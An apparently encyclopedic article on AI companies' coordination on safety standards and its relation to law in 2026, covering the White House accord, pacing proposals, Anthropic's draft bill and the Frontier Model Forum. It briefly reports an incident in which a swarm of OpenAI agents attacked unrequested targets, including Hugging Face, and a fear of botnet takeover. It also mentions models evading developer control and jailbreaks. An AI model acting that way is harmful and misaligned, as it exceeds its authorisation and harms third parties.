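# Industry-led international coordination on AI standards and its relation to binding law

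## What counts as coordination, a standard and binding law

Industry-led coordination on AI standards is the effort of competing AI companies to agree on common rules for building, testing and releasing AI systems, and to get governments in more than one country to accept those rules. The companies work through joint statements, bodies they set up and fund, and seats on the committees of much older organisations that write standards for many fields. Most of what they produce is voluntary. Its effect on binding law is disputed. It may prepare the way for a law, determine what the law will contain, or keep the law from passing.

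On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safeguards, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Earlier that day Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have required developers to open new models to a federal safety board before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

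### Coordination, promises and law

Companies coordinate when two or more of them agree to follow the same text or take the same steps. A developer that publishes its own safety policy or lobbies on its own has not coordinated, though its policy may become the first draft of a joint text. Coordination is international when the companies, or the governments they deal with, are from more than one country. The White House accord is a borderline case because the companies that signed it sell their products worldwide, but only one government signed.

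A standard is a written specification or set of requirements that many parties agree to use. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. For example, a manufacturer that cuts its A4 paper a centimetre short breaks no law, though it will probably lose customers. If a ministry's purchasing contract specifies A4, supplying the same sheets breaches the contract, even though the standard itself is unchanged.

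A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no authority can enforce in itself. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News noted in *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* that it is not legally enforceable. An authority may still have other grounds to act. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving consumers, and a promise the company never meant to keep can be part of the deception. Because the offence is the deception, the same reasoning does not automatically apply to a company that openly withdraws its promise.

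Standards bodies are organisations that write standards by a fixed procedure, with rules on who may propose a text, who may comment on drafts and how large a majority must approve the result. The main international ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the IEEE, an association of engineers. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work together on AI. None of these bodies can fine a company for ignoring its standards.

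A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, sometimes under a public regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, for instance, can fine American brokerage firms and expel them from membership. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. An industry group that only publishes advice is not a self-regulatory organisation, even if its name includes the word "authority".

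Binding law means a statute, regulation or treaty whose breach carries a legal consequence, such as a fine or an order to take a product off the market. A bill becomes binding law only after the legislature has passed it and any further steps, such as a president's signature, are complete. A joint statement with companies does not become law because a president signs it.

Who writes a rule and who can enforce it are separate questions, though campaigners often care about both. In a letter dated 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations asked Senate leaders for safety standards that government sets and companies must obey (ARI, 2026). A legislature can grant either demand without the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, has written a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Under European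 product law, by contrast, private committees draft technical texts to which the law then attaches legal effects.

### Technical, management and safety standards

The word "standard" covers documents with very different contents, and much confusion about AI standards and law comes from treating them as one thing.

A technical standard specifies how systems connect. It might fix the message format an AI agent from one company uses to call another company's software, or how an image file records its origin. Once such a standard is common, companies usually have a commercial reason to follow it, because a product that doesn't follow it won't work with anyone else's. The state often has little to add, and governments legislate mainly where the public has an interest in the connection that the companies lack. For example, the EU AI Act requires providers of certain systems to mark synthetic content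 in a machine-readable way, so someone has to specify the format.

Management standards concern how a company runs its processes. ISO and the IEC publish one for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and an auditor who certifies a company against it checks such things as who is responsible for risk, how the company assesses it and what records it keeps. The certificate covers the company's management system, not the safety of any particular model, and two companies can both hold it while tolerating quite different levels of danger. The internal controls, outside auditor and board committee that the signatories promised in the White House accord fall into this category. So does an idea Senator Thom Tillis raised the same day, when he told Roll Call that the industry might work out rules it could accept and "some sort of a certification", perhaps modelled on the international standards for quality management.

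Management standards appeal to legislators because they already exist and apply to almost any company. A statute can require a company to have a management system that meets the standard, or a court can treat certification to the standard as a sign of reasonable care. But a company can fully meet its legal duty and still release a dangerous product.

A safety standard sets a test that a model must pass, a threshold for passing and a consequence for failure, as a crash-test standard does for cars. A hypothetical standard for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, might forbid the release of a model that raises a novice's success rate at some dangerous laboratory task above a stated level. Such a rule is easy to put into law because an inspector can determine whether the model passed. It is hard to write, because experts must first agree on a measurement,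 and a test that is demanding one year may be trivial for the next year's models. The wording of this kind of standard also matters most to a company's revenue, since failing a release test can keep a product off the market, whereas failing a paperwork audit means doing more paperwork.

Ordinary usage is looser than this. According to Roll Call, the new board in the blocked Senate bill would set "enforceable technical standards", a phrase that could cover security controls and limits on the models themselves as well as how they connect. Many documents also fit more than one category. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It has a management part (who decides and who signs off) and a safety part (which result stops a release). When a statute draws on such a document, it matters a good deal which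 part the drafters used.

### Four relations between coordination and law

Coordination may simply come before law, as when companies agree on a practice and a legislature later passes a statute on the same subject. This describes only the order of events, and the companies may have had no influence on the statute.

A stronger possibility is that coordination shapes the law, so that the statute differs from what it would otherwise have been. The clearest form is codification, in which lawmakers write an existing voluntary practice into binding law. Coordination can also shape the law when an industry text leads drafters to leave out a duty.

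Displacement occurs when a voluntary scheme weakens, delays or prevents a binding law. Legislators may decide that the scheme has dealt with the problem, or opponents of the law may use it as a respectable reason to wait. Displacement differs from federal preemption, in which US federal law overrides state law. Preemption requires a rule with legal force, which a pledge lacks, so a pledge can stop a law only by changing what legislators are willing to vote for. Both can occur in one political bargain, for instance if Congress overrode strict state statutes and left only companies' voluntary promises in their place.

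Finally, coordination may follow the law. A statute sets out a duty in general terms, and companies then meet to agree on what it requires in practice. Europe's harmonised standards, which committees write at the European Commission's request, are an example. A duty to keep risk at an "acceptable" level means little until someone defines "acceptable", and whoever does so has some of a legislator's power, because the definition may affect how much the law requires.

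These relations can overlap, since the same document can precede a law, delay it and supply its wording. For example, legislators may cite a pledge signed by companies as a reason to put off a bill, and a later legislature may copy the pledge when it does act. The signatories of the September accord allowed for such a sequence when they wrote, in a line that Roll Call quotes, that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps". Critics who say the accord delayed regulation and supporters who say it prepared for regulation could both turn out to be right, about different years. The effect can also vary by place, as a text that delays a law in Washington may give a state legislature or a foreign ministry its first draft.

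### What would count as evidence

Whether the companies were ahead of the legislators or behind them depends on which dates one compares. A law has separate dates for its proposal, passage and entry into force, and a voluntary text has a similar history. The accord of September 2026 came before any federal statute with the duties in the blocked bill, but after the proposals. Ten weeks before the accord, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* that Senator Mark Warner was introducing legislation for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. The accord was also partly a restatement, since Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of its measures or had promised them before. The fairest comparison is between the first public version of a particular duty in an industry text and the first bill that contains the same duty.

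Showing that an industry text shaped a law requires evidence in the law that traces back to that text. Matching language is the evidence usually cited, but it is easy to overrate because phrases such as "risk assessment" and "independent auditor" are common in corporate governance. The companies promised an independent external auditor on 29 September, but the campaign groups in the ARI letter had demanded mandatory independent audits thirteen days earlier. If Congress one day requires audits, both camps could claim the credit. The details would help to decide between them, because the campaigners wanted audits of the models, while the companies promised an auditor who would assess whether their internal controls were working. An unusual definition or numerical threshold that appears in both texts is stronger evidence than any number of common phrases.

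When a statute or regulation cites the industry standard by name, it is clear that the drafters consulted it, but not how much they would have required without it. A series of drafts is the most informative record of that. If a bill contains a duty in March, a group of companies asks for narrower wording in April, and the May version adopts that wording, there is a good case that the companies influenced the bill. The case is stronger if nobody else asked for the change, or if the drafters gave the submission as their reason.

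Displacement is the hardest of the four to establish because it concerns a law that does not exist. There must have been a specific proposal with a real chance of passing, because most bills in the US Congress fail and a pledge can't be the cause every time. The proposal must have failed, stalled or been weakened. There must also be evidence linking that outcome to the pledge, such as legislators who cited the pledge as their reason or changed their votes after it appeared.

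The timing of the two events of 29 September is not enough to meet this test. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any one senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The bill's failure therefore does not show how many senators supported it. Separate talks between the parties were also in trouble before the White House released the accord. Early that morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators would even manage to introduce a joint bill before the November elections. But the order of events does not rule out the accord's influence either, because politicians can hold back when they know a pledge is coming. Testimony about their motives would be stronger evidence than the timing.

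Evidence that coordination followed law is easier to find. The companies' text often cites the statute and uses its vocabulary and headings, and the work may begin with a formal request from a public authority. The evidence is weaker if most of the industry already followed the practice, because the companies may only have relabelled it.

### Two ways to be misled

When a law follows a similar industry pledge, the pledge did not necessarily lead to the law. One possibility is that both have a common cause. After an accident or a scandal frightens the public, companies may promise to do better to reassure customers and investors, while legislators draft bills in response to voters' concerns. In that case, the law comes later mainly because legislatures are slow.

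In the autumn of 2026, the campaign groups in the ARI letter cited that summer's AI incidents as their reason for wanting a binding law. The day before the letter, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. The White House meeting where the companies signed the accord was also an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology, according to Rugaber and colleagues. If Congress had passed a safety law a few months later, the accord would have come first, but the same alarm could have explained both.

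If countries or states that went through the same alarm without a pledge passed much the same law, the pledge was probably not needed to produce it. Alarm can explain why a legislature acts, but it hardly explains why the legislature chooses one reporting deadline or testing threshold over another. A law that matches the pledge in such details needs a more specific explanation.

Selection is a subtler problem. Companies choose what to promise, and they have good reason to choose what they expect the law to require anyway, since such a promise requires little extra of them and earns some goodwill. When the law arrives and resembles the promise, an observer may credit the companies with shaping it, although they only predicted it and coordinated because they expected it.

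The September accord could be a case of this, though nothing public shows that its signatories reasoned this way. Warner's plan for mandatory testing had been public since July. Three days after the signing, Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, described industry leaders as bracing for a Congress under Democratic control. An executive who thought the next Congress would probably impose audits had good reason to volunteer for them beforehand, perhaps gaining a say in what an audit involves.

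Selection distorts measures of compliance in a similar way. A company that promises what it already does will keep its promise without changing anything, so a high rate of kept promises may reflect how companies chose them more than the force of a pledge. Promises that burden a company and that no legislature was close to requiring are more informative. If such a promise later appears in a statute in recognisable detail, the company's expectation of the law is a poor explanation for the match.

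## What AI companies have asked governments to coordinate

Since 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies have asked governments for licences, international inspectors, common testing standards and, most recently, a legal power to stop the training of a model. The requests differ most in who would write the rules and who could punish a company for breaking them.

### From licences to a standards body

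The first of these requests to get wide attention came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency would set safety standards and could revoke a developer's licence, and outside auditors would check compliance. Six days later, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence*, a post on OpenAI's website, that they expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. The international body for AI would inspect the largest projects, require audits and restrict deployment.

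An AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have less power to enforce rules than the comparison suggests. IAEA inspectors work under agreements that states have signed. If they find a violation, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. An AI agency would first need treaties, and then the cooperation of the governments whose companies it inspected.

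Neither body was created, and companies began asking for less. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was still recommending that lawmakers start with transparency legislation, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

On 17 June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had a working lunch in Evian, France, with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Altman wanted an international forum to set testing standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. Axios' *New global order* (2026)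 confirmed that Amodei urged the leaders in the closed session to "resist the temptation to splinter". A forum like the one Altman proposed couldn't stop a release unless a government gave it the power. Altman seems to have known this, since he told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

The American side was receptive. President Trump and three cabinet members discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global standards (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said leaders from other countries accepted that Washington could take the lead (Quartz, 2026). The lunch produced nothing binding, though Canada backed the idea of a US-led coalition (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026).

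Other governments had a new reason to be wary, because the week before, Anthropic had withdrawn its two most advanced models from all customers after a US order barred non-Americans from using them. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who concluded that countries needed to "build out and diversify". A say in the standards is worth less to other countries if the country that leads the standards body can also cut off their access to the models.

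By mid-July Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body, under US leadership, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the federal government should hold. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei called for a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release. Hassabis favoured an industry body similar to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning. Unless a statute makes membership compulsory, an industry body can only expel or exclude a company that won't take part, whereas a federal agency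 can still block that company's model.

In September Altman appeared at the UN Security Council, and OpenAI again asked for US leadership on global standards. By then Amodei had shifted his focus from testing models to slowing their development.

### Asking to be slowed down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

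The plan had three steps, each involving a wider group of participants. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to do so. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones where they could verify compliance.

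Amodei noted that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He probably had antitrust law in mind, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. So even companies that want only a voluntary agreement have a reason to ask governments for permission.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. At the end of the month, the companies signed the voluntary White House accord. On 30 November, with no sign of a new federal law, Amodei and OpenAI published longer proposals.

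In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei listed five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) highlighted a less noticed part of the proposal, under which government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. Parekh observed that this, together with the pacing rule, comes close to a licence to train. The proposal goes further than Altman's 2023 request, which the Senate heard mainly as a proposal about which models could reach the public.

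In September, Amodei suggested two ways to pace AI development: limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or stopping any model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second. A threshold lets a developer continue once its safeguards are good enough, while a limit on computing power slows careful and careless developers equally. But a threshold depends on measuring capability, and the developers don't agree on how to do that.

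Altman and Brockman made their own proposal a few hours after Amodei. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Downes (2026), the limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Labs would agree on the limits among themselves. Parekh pointed out that the proposal included no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement. Downes called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because an agreed threshold would at least give outsiders something to hold a company to, even though nobody could make the company stop there.

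OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the words that came next. If it gave each of those words a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

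Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This can make it much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A developer close to the perplexity limit could therefore keep adding dangerous skills through reinforcement learning.

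### Draft bills and political money

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft was much more cautious than the essays of Anthropic's chief executive. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

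*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would require the Commerce Department to convince a federal court before it could block a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Evaluators could certify themselves, so a developer could hire the least demanding one.

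The draft would also have preempted state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed in September 2025. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would also preempt such laws. But it sets standards for evaluators, and it lacks the clause in Anthropic's draft that would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did find Anthropic's draft better on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

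Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft put the company's published framework into legislative language, and that some ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The reply explains what the draft left out but not why it included the court procedure, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in the summer for an agency that could block a release outright. Cimino conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough", and the company said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

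In an essay six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be able to pass stricter rules on most matters. The essay is a stronger statement than the draft, but a legislator will learn more from the draft about what a company would settle for. Mowshowitz worried that the draft would anchor negotiations for that reason.

AI companies, their executives and their investors have funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Federal disclosures for 2025 put Meta's lobbying at about $26 million, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's at about $3 million each. Election spending was much larger. Leading the Future, which opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including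 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, to Leading the Future, and a person can oppose state laws while sincerely wanting limits that all the labs share. But state laws were the only binding rules on frontier safety that American legislators had passed. Fifteen months after Leading the Future set out to resist such laws, Brockman signed a proposal that gave no one the power to enforce it.

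Meta has openly opposed much of this agenda. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty for developers. It then set up its own super PACs and by February 2026 had set aside $65 million for state races. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, still attended the Evian lunch.

Nvidia, whose chips most frontier developers use, disagrees with Amodei on other issues. According to Parekh, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Amodei were on opposite sides over China and open-source AI throughout 2026. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, and his November essay supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, all aimed at China, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A cap on computing power would also have directly reduced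 demand for chips, but Amodei chose capability thresholds instead, which removes that threat to Nvidia's sales.

### Why companies ask for rules

Most businesses resist limits on what they may sell. Amodei explains the requests for such limits by saying that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to companies that don't, without reducing the danger from careless rivals. A company that wants to slow down would therefore gladly accept a rule that bound everybody.

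If this fear is real, companies should be willing to make some sacrifices before the law requires them. To some extent they have. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic's wait is between a sixth and a quarter of the one Amodei wants in law. Either a fear of being overtaken or a preference for undemanding gestures would explain the shorter wait, so the wait alone doesn't show which is the reason.

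The race explanation also predicts that companies will ask for enforcement, because an agreement without it leaves each of them exposed to cheating. Amodei's November essay, which says that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," fits this prediction well, but OpenAI's proposal of the same day fits it badly.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was leading the race it wanted to slow. A general slowdown tends to preserve the current order, which benefits the leader. Whether Amodei's plan would do so depends on the rule it uses. A fixed wait for every company protects the leader, while a capability threshold restrains the leader first because the leader reaches it first. However, the leader may also have the most staff to prove that its safeguards work.

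Another explanation is that the companies want one market with one rulebook. Brookings read the Evian proposals this way, and took Amodei's warning against splintering as a plea for uniform regulation. Axios took the same warning as a call for democracies to stand together against authoritarian states. The legislative record gives Brookings's reading some support. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws on frontier models if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, and Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden state laws. Amodei's later preference for a federal floor is evidence against this reading, since a floor lets states go further and create the patchwork that a uniform rulebook would prevent. Wanting uniformity is also little indication of how strict a company wants the rules to be, since on this account it would accept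 a demanding rulebook as readily as a lax one, provided its rivals faced the same rules.

Anthropic may also want protection from the government. The June order that forced it to withdraw its models cited an unspecified national security concern. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, wrote that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. That fear could explain the court procedure in the October draft and Amodei's November request for a defined administrative process. But if the government were Anthropic's main fear, the company probably would not have proposed giving it a new power over training.

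David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, offered a harsher explanation. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it oversees, but Sacks used it for rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. For example, if evaluators, audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. Sacks added that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

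One reply to Sacks's objection is that the rules would not apply to those models. Constantin found that the July plans covered only the small class of the most powerful systems, so a start-up that adapts a small model for insurers would have nothing to file. A newcomer that wanted to build a frontier model would have to comply, but it would also need billions of dollars for chips and power, and audits would cost little by comparison. VandeHei and Allen report a different reply, that safety advocates have long warned about small models too, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting more small models would weaken Sacks's objection but leave more of the danger from those models unregulated. The balance depends on where the statute sets its threshold and how easily a regulator can lower it later.

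Amodei's position on lawsuits also counts against Sacks's argument. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei wrote that compliance with the new law should not protect companies from liability. An incumbent that wanted the law to shield it would try to make compliance a defence in court.

Some critics share Sacks's suspicion of the companies but want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that none was needed but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. These critics expect the companies to write rules that are too weak, while Sacks expects rules that are too heavy for anyone else. The October draft is better evidence that the rules would be too weak than that they would be too heavy. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace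 the Frontier?*, answered that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR, the non-profit evaluator that Anthropic has let in, can report its findings but can't impose fines.

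## The bodies companies set up themselves

AI companies had already begun to write some of their own rules, through non-profit bodies they fund and govern, by the time they were asking governments for common ones. The main such body for frontier safety has been the Frontier Model Forum. Like METR, it cannot fine developers.

### How practice becomes a shared text

Suppose three developers each test whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. One gives the model a written exam, another compares novices working with and without the model, and the third hires virologists to question it. An industry body starts by getting each company to disclose its method, either to the other members or only to the body's staff. The staff then draft a text based on what the methods have in common. If all three companies compare the model with what a novice could find using a search engine, for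 example, the draft can recommend that comparison. Where the methods differ, the draft lists the options or uses more general wording. After the members comment on the text and approve it, the body publishes it or shares it only with members.

Member approval pulls the text towards what all members already do, since a company has little reason to approve a sentence that puts it in the wrong. In its report on testing for dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Model Forum presented its members' practices as "a field-wide perspective, not a description of any single organization's methodology". The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) outlines how members bring in outside testers "where appropriate", wording that a company could approve even if it never found outside testing appropriate. In the same report, the Forum acknowledged that members often differ in what they want from outside assessments,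 and that results are hard to compare because technical standards are lacking. Such texts are good evidence of what is normal in the industry but much weaker evidence of what would be safe. A safety team at a company that lags behind can still use them in an argument with its own management.

When a test concerns biological weapons, publishing the details can help people who would misuse them, so whether to publish is a separate decision. The Frontier Model Forum's biology group, which met every two months with specialists from inside and outside the companies, proposed three tiers of disclosure in March 2025, under which some results would be public, some would go only to trusted experts, and some would stay private. Two months later, the group published a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about a threshold of biological capability above which a model may need further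 assessment or stronger safeguards, according to the Forum's *Annual Report* (2025).

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. No law required it, but five days earlier they and three other companies had promised the White House, among other things, to set up or join a body for sharing safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, and it still had six members when its executive director spoke to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). All six are American, though Google's DeepMind has its headquarters in London. No Chinese or independent European developer belongs.

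The Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier developer is too broad to explain its narrow membership. Under the Forum's *Our mission*, a model counts as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer whose best model is eight months behind the leader would qualify. The other criteria, listed in the Forum's *Membership*, are stricter. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, publish its guidelines for handling those risks, support outside research, and commit to at least three years of funding. It must also show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", but it could meet that condition by having such a process, without ever delaying a model.

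The Frontier Model Forum is legally an American business league, the tax category that covers chambers of commerce. Such leagues may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Each member has one seat on the board, and four of the six board members listed in the 2024–25 annual report had jobs in policy or public affairs. The Forum's *Our purpose* (2023) also describes plans for an advisory board with diverse backgrounds. The Forum's current governance description mentions only the director and the members' board, and it gives no voting rule, so an outsider can't tell from it whether one company can block wording that the other five accept.

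Member fees brought the Forum $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Meta alone spent more than eight times the larger sum on lobbying in 2025. The Forum also manages a separate research fund of about $12 million, contributed by its four founding companies and several philanthropies. One grant paid for a 322-question test on practical problems in virology, which governments, academic researchers and the companies can all use. The test may be the Forum's most useful product for outsiders, because it lets them measure a model without relying on the developer's word.

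Most of the Frontier Model Forum's own work falls into four streams: biology, cyber capabilities, the security of the AI systems themselves, and safety frameworks. Its *Publications* page lists five technical reports between April 2025 and February 2026. They follow the order in which a developer would apply a safety framework. The developer first assesses whether a model has a dangerous capability and compares the result with a threshold. If the model is over the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and assesses whether they reduce the risk enough. Outside assessors can check either stage. The fifth report applies this process to cyberattacks.

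The Forum probably played a smaller part in pioneering these frameworks than the key role it claims. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, while the Forum published its first brief on what a framework should contain in November 2024. The Forum's contribution was a common vocabulary, which matters for the law because a legislator can more easily copy one generic description than reconcile six corporate ones.

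In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company loses little by reporting a jailbreak, since the same prompt often works on several models and the warning doesn't help a rival win customers. It has more to lose by reporting a new capability, because competitors learn how far ahead it is.

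Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) announced that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. It gave no numbers, no breakdown by company and no example of a model that a member changed after a warning. Confidentiality explains some of this, but outsiders cannot tell whether members share a lot or almost nothing. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

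Governments are not automatically part of this exchange. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's slides for a government workshop that May, distinguishes the Forum's voluntary sharing from mandatory reports to an authority, in which the Forum plays no part. The Forum also warned against rules that would inadvertently make sharing trigger a duty to report. The worry is reasonable, because companies will send fewer warnings if they expect a regulator to read every one. But keeping the two separate also means that five rival companies may learn of a danger before any public official does.

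The Forum can do very little to a member that ignores its guidance. Its membership criteria state no penalties, and its published rules don't let it inspect a company or halt a release. It could presumably end a membership, but it has only six members, so with each departure it would lose a good part of its budget and one of its few sources of warnings. Members also disagree openly about regulation without consequence. Meta, for example, kept its membership after refusing to sign the EU's code of practice.

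The Forum has more influence when it takes its members' views to organisations with wider authority. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) presented their consensus to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was drafting a standard on testing AI. A more formal project to write a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI began in 2026 at INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited government, academia and civil society to take part alongside industry, and quoted the Forum's director in support. The companies lose some control at INCITS because outsiders can object to a draft, but the result will have more authority than a trade body's report.

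### Coalitions with a wider membership

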